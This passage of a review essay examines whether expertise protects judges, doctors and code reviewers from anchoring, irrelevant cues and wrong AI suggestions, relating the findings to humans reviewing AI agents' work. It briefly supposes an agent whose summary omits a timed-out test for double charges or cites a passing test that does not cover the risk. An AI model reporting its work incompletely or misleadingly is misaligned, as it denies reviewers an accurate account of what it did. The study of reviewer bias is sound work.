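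The comparison with New York does not show that experience protected the Canadian judges, who had mostly served for five to ten years. The New York cap was about twice as high, and the Canadians already knew that theirs existed. The Canadian result also came almost entirely from judges who heard about the cap from the defendant. They may have sensibly inferred that a defendant who brings up the maximum must be worried about a large award, although Rachlinski and colleagues argue that the reminder should not have mattered whoever gave it.

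The effect of case order is harder to justify. Judges sentenced two unrelated defendants, one for manslaughter and one for a lighter crime, in random order. The lighter crime was a threat with an unloaded gun in the military judges' version and an assault in the other judges' version.

| Judges | Lighter crime: sentenced first / after manslaughter | Manslaughter: sentenced first / after lighter crime |
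|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.15 / 1.61 years | 8.52 / 6.65 years |
| Arizona | 0.56 / 0.82 years | 9.12 / 9.06 years |
| Netherlands (including suspended time) | 0.14 / 0.76 years | 6.46 / 5.79 years |

All three groups punished the lighter crime more severely when it followed the manslaughter. Only the military judges gave a significantly shorter sentence for manslaughter when it followed the lighter crime.

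In the last experiment, 242 Ohio judges were asked to compensate a teacher who had lost an arm. In his testimony, the teacher mentioned a television court show on which "a victim like me" had won an award. Some judges read that the award was $150,000, some that it was $10 million, and some saw no figure. The materials said that the judge had already ruled the remark irrelevant. Median awards were $500,000 after the low figure, $750,000 with no figure, and $1 million after the high one. Only the low figure's effect held up in both of the main statistical analyses.

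This case also shows that the anchoring index can understate an anchor's effect. The teacher would have received twice as much after the high figure as after the low one, but the index based on the medians is only (1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10,000,000 − 150,000), or about 0.05, because the two anchors were so far apart.

Half of the Ohio judges also read about three real awards in other injury cases, which should have given them a better sense of scale. These examples did not remove the effect of the low figure. They raised awards in general, so relevant numbers can evidently act as anchors too.

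Rachlinski and colleagues checked whether years on the bench changed the anchor's effect in the months-against-years experiment and the Ohio experiment, and found no significant difference in either. They were comparing judges with other judges, all of whom started with a lawyer's knowledge, so the result can't show whether judges do better than the public.

### Irrelevant influences in real sentences

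Judges have a stronger reason to be careful with real defendants, but court records suggest that irrelevant influences still affect their decisions. In *Judicial Scarring*, Srinivasan (2023) analysed 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In the ten days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, judges gave other defendants sentences 97 days longer (13% of the average) than did judges in the same courthouse who had not recently sentenced a murderer.

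This fits the case-order experiments, in which a long sentence in one case led to a longer sentence in the next. But judges who have just handled a murder case may also be angrier or more worried about crime, and Srinivasan cannot rule out explanations other than anchoring. The increase was larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer and for those facing more serious charges. The defendant's race shouldn't matter if a long sentence only changed how long a year seemed to the judge.

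Campbell (2023) found that Pennsylvania judges were 3.5 percentage points more likely to send offenders to prison just after their 20th birthday than just before it, although a few days of age should make almost no difference. This arbitrary boundary seems to have affected whether someone went to prison, not only how long the sentence was.

### When judges resist

The best evidence that legal expertise protects judgement comes from a study of a different kind of irrelevant cue. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave problems in statutory interpretation to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem was whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. In one version the water was for immigrants crossing the border illegally, and in another it was for workers building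 a fence to keep them out. Who the water was for should not affect whether the containers count as litter.

Members of the public tended to interpret the law in ways that suited their own values, and law students did so only slightly less. Judges and lawyers did not, even though the judges were as divided as the public on political questions such as climate change and marijuana legalisation.

This counts as protection, but it looks specific to the task, since the judges' resistance did not extend to political questions outside the law. Lawyers did as well as judges, which suggests that rank did not protect the judges. The comparison can't prove that practising law caused the difference, because people who become lawyers and stay in the profession may differ from others to begin with.

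Judges were less consistent when they had to ignore facts that the law excludes. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested several kinds of these facts in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005). The judges disregarded a confession that police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. They also judged whether police had good enough grounds for a search without being swayed by what the search had found.

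But other inadmissible facts did influence the judges, including a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client, the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped, a plaintiff's old criminal convictions, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing. Offers made in settlement talks also influenced them. Rachlinski and colleagues recall that judges awarded less to an injured plaintiff after learning that he would have settled for $175,000, and more after learning that he wanted at least $10 million. The materials had reminded the judges that they could not use this information.

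Most of these facts are not irrelevant cues under the definition used here. A plaintiff who would settle for $175,000 may know that the case is weak, so the offer is diagnostic evidence that the law excludes for other reasons. Informative facts were not always harder to ignore than meaningless ones. The judges disregarded a confession, which is among the most informative kinds of evidence, but junior lawyers were influenced by a roll of two dice.

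### Do rules explain the difference?

Legal rules might explain why judges resist some cues and not others. Judges have rules for which facts count when they interpret a statute, but rarely for how to convert the gravity of an offence into a sentence in months. Without such a method, any number they come across could influence them.

The results on littering and dice fit this explanation well. So does the manslaughter case in Arizona, where the law sets a minimum of 7 years, a standard sentence of 10.5 and a maximum of 21. Judges there gave almost the same sentence whichever case came first. The military judges had only a maximum of 15 years to guide them, and their sentences shifted by nearly two years.

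The lighter crime in Arizona fits less well. It also had a minimum, standard and maximum sentence (0.5, 1 and 1.5 years), yet judges still gave sentences nearly 50% longer for it when they had sentenced the manslaughter first. Only 39 Arizona judges took part, so neither result is strong evidence.

Rachlinski and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which bankruptcy judges had to set a new interest rate on a trucker's loan. The law told them to start from the prime rate, a standard bank lending rate, add something for the risk of non-payment, and ignore the loan's original rate. Judges who saw that the original rate was 21% set a higher new rate than judges who did not see it. The original rate could have influenced how much they added for risk, since the law left that amount to their judgment.

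The inadmissible facts are the biggest problem for the explanation. Clear rules excluded the privileged conversation and the sexual history, and judges did not need to convert anything into months to decide whether a defendant was guilty. These facts still influenced them, so a rule against using a fact evidently isn't enough to keep it from affecting a judge's decision.

A narrower version of the explanation fits the results better. Judges may resist an irrelevant fact when they have a method for getting from the permitted facts to an answer, because that leaves little for the irrelevant fact to influence. Lawyers learn to interpret a statute by working through its words and purpose, and courts have developed detailed tests for when a search is justified. By contrast, a judge who must disregard a woman's sexual history still has to decide whether to believe her, and no legal test settles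 that. This version was fitted to the results after the fact, and it doesn't obviously explain the confession result. A proper test would give the same judges the same irrelevant cue with and without a method for reaching the answer.

Giving judges a method can also distort their decisions if the method is wrong. In Maryland, officials often made mistakes on the forms that convert an offence into a recommended sentence, and Rachlinski and colleagues cite research showing that the mistaken recommendations influenced judges. Bennett (2014), a federal judge who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, makes a related complaint about the US federal guidelines in *Confronting Cognitive "Anchoring Effect" and "Blind Spot" Biases In Federal Sentencing*. Bennett notes that sentences barely changed after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, although many judges disliked them, and blames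 anchoring. Judges may instead have given the guidelines weight because the law still required judges to consider them.

The narrower explanation suggests that, when people review agents' work, protection depends on the question as well as the reviewer. An engineer who knows payments has a method for checking whether a retry could charge a customer twice, but no comparable method for scoring the change out of 100 or estimating how many hours it would have taken a person. If the results from courts carry over, which nobody has tested on agent transcripts, the engineer's expertise should offer more protection on the double-charge question than on the score.

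## How doctors handle a diagnosis suggested in advance

Doctors often see a possible diagnosis before they examine the patient. A triage nurse notes what the problem might be, or software marks part of a scan as suspicious. Reviewers of agents' work are in a similar position when they read in the agent's summary that the retry logic is safe, or when an earlier reviewer has already approved the change. Unlike the dice in the sentencing experiment, these cues usually carry some information about the right answer.

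### When following a suggestion is a mistake

Fallible advice is a suggested answer that is informative but sometimes wrong. Unlike an irrelevant cue, it deserves some weight, depending on how reliable the adviser is compared with the recipient.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A doctor's own reading is right with probability d, the advice is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the doctor is right is

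d(1 − a) / [d(1 − a) + a(1 − d)]

The figures below are invented.

| Doctor right alone | Advice right | Doctor right when they disagree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 63% | Keep own answer |
| 60% | 70% | 39% | Follow the advice |
| 80% | 90% | 31% | Follow the advice |

A doctor in the bottom row does better overall by following the advice, even though it will sometimes lead them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. One such switch is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, which requires that the doctor's own reading deserved more trust than the machine's suggestion.

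In the top two rows, the expert should keep their answer and the novice should switch, so experts would change their answers less than novices even if nobody were biased. This makes protection hard to measure. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a similar case among doctors treating strokes. With a language model's support, the share of correct treatment decisions rose from 67% to 83% among junior specialists and from 60% to 85% among non-specialists. Expert specialists showed no significant gain, probably because they were already doing well. To show that expertise protects people from bad advice, a study has to find that experts overweight advice less than novices do, which is harder than finding that they give it less weight.

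### A triage note about heart failure

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied a suggestion that added very little to what doctors could already find out. They examined 108,019 visits to emergency departments at US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018, all by patients who were short of breath and had a recorded diagnosis of heart failure. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors need to find quickly.

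Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits. The figures below adjust for differences between the patients.

| Outcome | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
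| Embolism found in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism found within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested for embolism about a third less often and took longer to do it. Yet embolisms turned up about equally often in both groups over the following month, which suggests that the note delayed some diagnoses. In the raw counts, emergency doctors found 2 of the 43 embolisms eventually diagnosed in patients whose note mentioned heart failure, compared with 231 of 1,081 in the other patients. The counts for the first group are too small to estimate the delay precisely.

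One objection is that nurses didn't mention heart failure at random. In a commentary for the research digest JournalFeed, Walsh-Blackmore points out that patients without the note were more likely to have a racing heart, recent cancer or an earlier clot, all of which make an embolism more likely. They were also less likely to have recently been in hospital for heart failure. Some of the tests counted as embolism tests also have other uses.

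Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same doctor, so the result doesn't simply reflect some doctors ordering more tests than others. A smaller sample of closely matched patients gave similar results. Their best argument is the 30-day rate, since patients with the note should have had fewer embolisms if the note correctly pointed away from embolism. The margin of error allows for a rate from about a fifth lower to a third higher among patients with the note, so the note might have carried a little information.

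The doctors may also have been responding to something the records don't show, such as swollen legs or a patient who said their heart trouble had come back. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out. They also didn't compare doctors by experience, so the study is evidence that a suggestion can affect practising doctors, but it doesn't test whether expertise protects against that effect.

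### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared doctors by experience. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that guide a patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

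The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), an announcement by RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct after right suggestion | Correct after wrong suggestion | Drop |
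|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced group's drop was 36.8 points, compared with 59.9 for the inexperienced group, a difference of 23.1 points or about 39%. The moderately experienced group's drop was only 3.4 points smaller than the inexperienced group's. The groups differed most clearly when wrong suggestions made a mammogram look more serious than it was. In those cases, the average bias score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group.

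After wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right 25.7 percentage points more often than the inexperienced group. But there were only five of them, and the spread of scores within the two groups gives that gap a margin of error of about 13 points. Experience probably helped, but it could have helped only half as much as the averages suggest. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

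Some of what looks like automation bias may have been reasonable trust, since readers who had just seen ten correct suggestions had grounds to think the system was better than it was. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the first ten suggestions served to establish the system's credibility. It also warns against applying the figures to ordinary practice because the system was simulated. But an earlier experiment, *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, found that a run of correct suggestions didn't make doctors more likely to accept the next one.

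A radiologist who copied every suggestion in the second set would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. The rates in the table imply overall scores of roughly 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The two less experienced groups would therefore have done better by copying every suggestion, because they also overruled about a fifth of the correct ones. They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, and trusting the system less overall wouldn't have solved that. Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, the results can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

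Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors, in which someone accepts a wrong suggestion. People also make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which faulty detection software led readers to miss cancers they had caught without it. An agent's summary that leaves out the timed-out test for double charges could cause the same kind of error.

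The word "automation" may overstate the machine's role. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it was labeled as AI advice.

### How far pathologists move towards a machine's estimate

Researchers can measure reliance more finely when the answer is a number. The weight of advice is

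(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the machine's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight given to the machine's estimate is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0.5 is about right when the adviser is independent and equally accurate. The anchoring index in the sentencing experiments is a similar measure, but the correct value there was 0.

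In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology professionals estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the participants repeated the task with predictions from a real image-analysis system, about half of which were highly accurate. They gave the predictions nearly as much weight as their own first estimates, and on average their answers got closer to the truth.

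The results are different when answers are judged only by whether they place a sample above or below 25%, the level required for one common DNA test. Participants then switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a wrong AI prediction in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and from wrong to right after a correct prediction in only 29. Earlier medical studies found similar rates of harmful switches, from 6% to 11% of cases. A few of these switches might have happened without the AI, because people who repeat a visual estimate after two weeks don't always give the same answer, and no group repeated the task without the AI for comparison.

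More experienced participants relied on the system less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it completely), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by about 0.18 from the lowest band (under 5 years) to the highest (over 15). But only two participants were in the lowest band, and the scale doesn't distinguish moves towards good predictions from moves towards bad ones. The experienced pathologists may have been resisting the system's mistakes, or they may just have been more attached to their own estimates.

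### Irrelevant details and recently seen patients

Other medical experiments used cues that deserved no weight. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) gave 55 residents (doctors training in a specialty) different versions of four cases. Some versions included extra symptoms that were typical of a disease but didn't help to distinguish it from the alternatives. These symptoms made the odds that a resident would diagnose the disease 2.83 times as high. If half the residents would have chosen the disease without them, an increase of that size would raise the share to 74%.

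These irrelevant details strengthened the judgement, unlike most of those in the audit experiments. The resemblance account predicts this effect for details that fit the category. The residents had all learned Bayesian reasoning, but that evidently didn't prevent the effect.

An earlier patient's diagnosis can be another irrelevant cue. After seeing someone with hepatitis, a doctor may diagnose hepatitis in the next patient with yellow skin because it comes easily to mind. Psychologists call this availability bias. The earlier case might be informative in an outbreak, but not when researchers assign the cases at random.

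*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) tested 62 medical residents in the Netherlands. The residents first judged whether the diagnoses given for some example cases were plausible, then diagnosed eight new cases. Four of the new cases resembled diseases they had just seen but had different causes. Finally, the residents took a rapid test of whether particular findings went with particular diseases. The researchers divided them into two groups by their scores on discriminating features, the findings that distinguish a disease from others that look like it.

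The table shows how many times residents wrongly gave the look-alike diagnosis in four cases. The shifts are as reported, so they may differ slightly from the gaps between the rounded averages.

| Residents | Had not just seen the look-alike | Had just seen it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledge of discriminating features | 0.61 | 0.97 | +0.35 |
| More knowledge of discriminating features | 0.52 | 0.35 | −0.16 |

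Protection is therefore 0.35 − (−0.16) = 0.51 wrong diagnoses per four cases. Unlike Shelton's audit study, this study directly tested the difference between the two shifts, which was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The residents who resisted the cue had more task-specific knowledge than those who didn't, but the two groups had almost the same amount of clinical practice (3.3 and 3.5 years on average), reported similar experience with the diseases, and spent about the same time on each case.

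This study is small, but it is the closest match in medicine to the protection an organisation would want from an expert reviewer. The shift within the less knowledgeable group narrowly missed statistical significance, and the residents took the knowledge test after making their diagnoses, which could have affected their scores. People who know more about diseases may also differ in other ways.

A second experiment addressed that last problem by randomly assigning which knowledge people gained. In Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues' *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), 91 medical residents in Brazil spent two hours comparing similar-looking diseases and checking their answers against those of experts. Half practised on causes of jaundice and half on causes of chronic diarrhoea. A week later, they saw a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory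 bowel disease, then diagnosed six new cases, three from each group of diseases. When the new cases resembled the one they had just seen, residents who had practised on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.24 for those who had practised on the other group.

The researchers conclude that the exercise protected residents from the bias, but their data support this less firmly than the headline suggests. They report that seeing a look-alike harmed only the unprotected group, whose score fell from 0.41 to 0.24. However, the 0.41 comes from diseases that this group had practised, and the 0.24 from diseases it hadn't. Sorting the same four averages by practice separates the two effects:

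| Diseases | Had not just seen a look-alike | Had just seen one | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Not practised | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.12 |

Protection is now 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11, and the study's corresponding comparison was not significant (p = 0.17). The exercise clearly made residents more accurate in cases where they might be misled. It probably also made them less susceptible to the cue, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

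For the payments change, a discriminating feature would be whether the service reuses the idempotency key when it retries a charge. A service that creates a new key for every attempt looks protected but could still charge a customer twice. Nobody has tested whether the medical results carry over to software, but if they do, an engineer who knows this distinction should be harder to mislead than one who has only reviewed a lot of code.

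### Do errors come from bias or from missing knowledge?

Medical researchers disagree about what these experiments imply for ordinary diagnostic errors. Many believe that most such errors come from faulty reasoning by doctors who know enough to get the answer right. The Dutch study cites a review of 100 errors, which attributed only about 3% of them to gaps in knowledge. On this view, doctors need to learn to notice biases and slow down.

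The other side replies that reviewers who know the outcome can't reliably identify a bias, and that missing knowledge can look like poor reasoning. In one example from that review, a doctor diagnosed sepsis in a patient whose white blood cell count was high but stable because of a bone marrow disorder. Reviewers said the doctor had given the count too much importance, but a doctor who didn't know that the disorder could produce such a count would have made the same mistake.

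Efforts to sort errors by cause give mixed results. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* covers 111 attempts to diagnose five hormone disorders, 52 of which were wrong. The main cause of error was inadequate knowledge in one disorder and settling on an answer too soon in another. Contrary to the knowledge account, lack of knowledge did not cause a larger share of the errors in rare diseases than in common ones.

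Mamede and colleagues argue that bias and missing knowledge often act together. In the Dutch results, less knowledgeable residents made more of the look-alike errors when they had just seen the misleading disease, but more knowledgeable residents did not. Removing the misleading case or supplying the missing knowledge could each have prevented some of those errors, so it makes little sense to attribute each error to a single cause.

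The two sides make different predictions about training. According to the Brazilian study, courses on cognitive bias have made doctors more aware of it but have largely not reduced their errors. This favours teaching the subject matter over teaching about bias. However, knowledge may not help with every cue. The Dutch researchers acknowledge conflicting findings, including an experiment on irrelevant numbers in which experts were as vulnerable as novices, and they expect knowledge to protect less against emotional influences.

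### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give fluent reasons along with their answers, which could make their advice more persuasive than a category on a mammogram. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice for three cases.

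Doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the effect on those cases may have been about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that around 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

The trial shows that AI training doesn't make doctors immune to wrong advice, but it can't show whether the training helped because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without advice, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice.

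Doctors can also be slow to stop trusting a system that is repeatedly wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI system classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment, though all were equally sensitive. The doctors treated the patients and saw results that contradicted the classification, but they struggled to learn from those results.

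Few studies test whether experience helps people resist wrong advice from language models specifically. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that with AI systems in general, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than more experienced or specialised colleagues. This fits the mammogram results. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared how much a language model helped intermediate and senior orthopaedic doctors, 42 in total. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.10), but the researchers warn that their study was too small to show that the groups benefited equally.

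*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on when doctors follow a language model. The study's 46 doctors, nearly all qualified specialists or residents in dermatology, each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with passages from medical texts, judged whether the passages supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

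The researchers found that doctors who were wrong switched to the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and doctors who were right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. A comparison of experts and novices would need both figures, because people who ignore all advice would score 100% on the second and 0% on the first.

Judged by accuracy alone, these doctors trusted the model too little. In the 219 decisions where only the doctor or only the model was right, the model was right 171 times, and a doctor who always adopted its answer would have scored about 87%. When the model was wrong, doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited passages supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

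The passages may not have misled the doctors, who rated them after seeing the model's answer. Doctors already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues suspect that many passages were about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased AI recommendations.

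Agents often cite evidence in a similar way in their reports, by pointing to a test log or a line of code. If an agent reports that no customer can be charged twice and links to a passing test, the engineer needs to check whether the test retries a charge that has already gone through. A test that only retries charges the bank has declined would pass even if customers could be charged twice.

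## How code reviewers respond to an author's rank and to AI labels

Most software teams require a second engineer to review a change before it joins the shared code. The author submits a pull request with the proposed change and a description. The reviewer compares the old and new code, may look at test results, and then approves the change, asks for revisions or rejects it. The pull request page usually shows the author's name and photo, sometimes a job title, and increasingly whether the author used AI. Much of what agents produce is code, so experiments on code review resemble the review of agents' work more closely than experiments on auditors, judges or doctors do.

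### Job titles at Microsoft

Butler and colleagues tested job titles and AI labels together on 447 software engineers at Microsoft in autumn 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. The page presented each author as either a Level 1 engineer, the lowest grade, or a Principal engineer, three grades higher. The code's description said either that the author had used AI to help generate it or that no AI was involved. The researchers paired the labels with the code at random.

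Engineers rated the code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when a Principal engineer had supposedly written it, and rated the author's competence 0.18 standard deviations higher. They saw code attributed to Level 1 engineers as lower in quality, harder to read and less secure, and thought those engineers were more likely to give up easily.

These effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a rating of the Principal version would be higher than a rating of the Level 1 version about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the title had no influence. The arbitrary numbers in the German sentencing experiments had effects about five times as large. The title also had no detectable effect on how many comments reviewers left or whether they would recommend the author for a job.

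Some of the shift in ratings may be reasonable, because in ordinary work a job title is fair evidence about the author. It could also be weak evidence about security, since a reviewer can miss a flaw in a short piece of code. The title shifted readability ratings about as much as security ratings, but the effect on readability is the hardest to justify, because the reviewer has just read the code and knows how hard it was to follow.

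Butler and colleagues also used their result to interpret an earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google. Senior engineers there had about 62% lower odds of heavy pushback from reviewers than junior engineers did, but that may be because they wrote better code. The Google gap is equivalent to 0.53 standard deviations, and the title's effect on competence ratings was 0.18 standard deviations, so bias could account for roughly a third of the gap. The researchers offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It may be too high, because the title didn't change the number of comments, which was their closest measure to pushback.

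The experiment found no significant difference between senior and junior engineers in how much the author's title affected their ratings. Butler and colleagues conclude that the bias was universal in their sample, but the data are too imprecise to show that. The p-value for the title's effect on code ratings implies a margin of error of about 0.09 around the estimate of 0.15. If about half the reviewers counted as senior, the margin for the difference between the two groups' shifts is twice as large, about 0.18. The study could easily have missed a difference as large as junior reviewers shifting their ratings by 0.24 and senior reviewers by only 0.06.

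It is also unclear how many reviewers noticed the author's title. After each review, the engineers picked the author's level from four options, and only 48.1% of their answers matched the title they had been shown. The answers tracked how highly the engineers had rated the code, so the researchers think many gave their own estimate of the author's skill. One engineer in a pilot had thought the question was too easy to be meant literally. But if many engineers never noticed the title, it must have had a larger effect on those who did.

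### Do professionals learn to defer to rank?

*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that a developer's stated rank and pay had little effect on how 37 university students judged bug fixes. The students reviewed six fixes to a large Java program while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. A label attributed each fix to either a "Senior Developer" paid $100 an hour or a "Developer" paid $40. Students accepted 54% of the fixes attributed to the senior developer and 57% of the others, and spent almost the same time on each (429 and 420 seconds). Their quality ratings did not differ significantly. However, they looked more at the relevant parts of the program when the fix was attributed to the senior developer.

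Priority labels may also have influenced the students' judgement. The students spent about a tenth longer on fixes marked as high priority, which seems sensible. But they also rated the quality of those fixes higher, even though urgency doesn't make a fix better written. The higher rating is weak evidence (p = 0.03), because overall quality was only one of six ratings the students gave.

Butler and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because professionals work in a hierarchy and learn to treat rank as a sign of skill, while students have little experience of hierarchy. If they are right, a career in software makes reviewers more susceptible to an author's rank. Their explanation is plausible because earlier workplace research, which they cite, found that employees who knew little about their teammates used tenure and technical certificates as signs of expertise.

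However, the student study was too small to rule out an effect like the one at Microsoft. With about 111 ratings for each author label, its margin of error was around 0.25 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a true effect of 0.15. The students may have been just as susceptible as the engineers.

The studies also differed in more than who took part. The students had up to ten minutes for each fix and could explore the whole program, while the engineers saw only a short piece of code, so the students had less reason to rely on a title. The titles may also have been less meaningful to the students. Microsoft employees know what a Principal engineer is, but an hourly rate at an unnamed company may mean little to a student.

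A proper test would show the same code and the same titles to students and professionals. The Microsoft data allow a rough version. Engineers in the lowest grades have generally spent less time in the hierarchy, so if the idea is right, they should have shifted less than senior engineers. They did not shift significantly less, but this is the same imprecise comparison as before, so it is very weak evidence against the idea.

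### Mixed results for AI labels

The AI label in the Microsoft experiment had no detectable effect on any rating. The estimated change in ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.13 to +0.06. The label was a single sentence in plain text, and Butler and colleagues did not formally check whether people noticed it. Some evidently did, since 28 of 238 written remarks on code with the AI label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on code without it.

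In an earlier experiment at another large technology company, reported in *Research*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate identical Python code. Reviewers who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Çıtak (2025), covering the research for a technology news site, reported that the AI label did not significantly change ratings of the code itself.

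Butler and colleagues found that the lower rating for the engineer came almost entirely from reviewers who didn't use the company's AI assistant. Their ratings of the engineer dropped by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among reviewers who did use it. Reviewers could reasonably rate the engineer lower and the code the same, because code that an AI helped to write is weaker evidence of the engineer's own skill, but this reasoning should apply whoever the reviewer is.

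That split might explain the null result at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally. The other 2.2% were about ten people, too few to compare with the rest. If it does, using AI tools protects reviewers from overreacting to an AI label. Using AI tools is different from having expertise in the code, though, and people who avoid AI assistants may have distrusted them to begin with.

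Papers on this subject often cite *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) as evidence of a bias against code written by machines. In that experiment, 37 students in a brain scanner had 25 seconds to accept or reject each of 60 small code changes. The researchers attributed each change to a man, a woman or an automated repair tool, a kind of bug-fixing program that predates today's language models.

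| Supposed author | Changes accepted |
|---|---|
| Woman | 84.4% |
| Man | 79.7% |
| Automated tool | 78.0% |

The three rates differ significantly, but mainly because the students favoured changes attributed to women. The gap between the tool and men is only 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 5. Butler and colleagues say the students acknowledged a bias against machines about three times as large as their gender bias. The original figure, however, compares the students' 23 negative remarks about the supposedly machine-written changes with their 8 positive ones. The students believed they had seen a difference in quality, although people had written all of the code.

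People who react to the label don't always dislike machine-written code. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) found in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* that participants reviewed code differently depending on its supposed source, but were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested how reviewers respond to a label naming a language model. The 32 participants worked at 20 software organisations and had an average of seven years' experience. They reviewed four Python files based on code that people had written before modern AI coding tools existed. A comment attributed some sections to a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given section with the comment, and others saw it without.

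Participants looked longer at sections labelled as AI-written, by up to 60% when the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped, which the researchers use as a sign of thoroughness, stayed about the same. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 said they had applied different criteria to the code labelled as AI-written, for example by putting more weight on whether its logic was correct.

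The extra time may have had causes other than distrust of the AI. The label came with coloured highlighting, which attracts attention, and with the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some of them to check whether the code did what it asked for. Because the prompt was useful information, the experiment didn't isolate an irrelevant cue. Khojah and colleagues also didn't evaluate whether participants found the planted faults, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews.

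### What reviewers say they do

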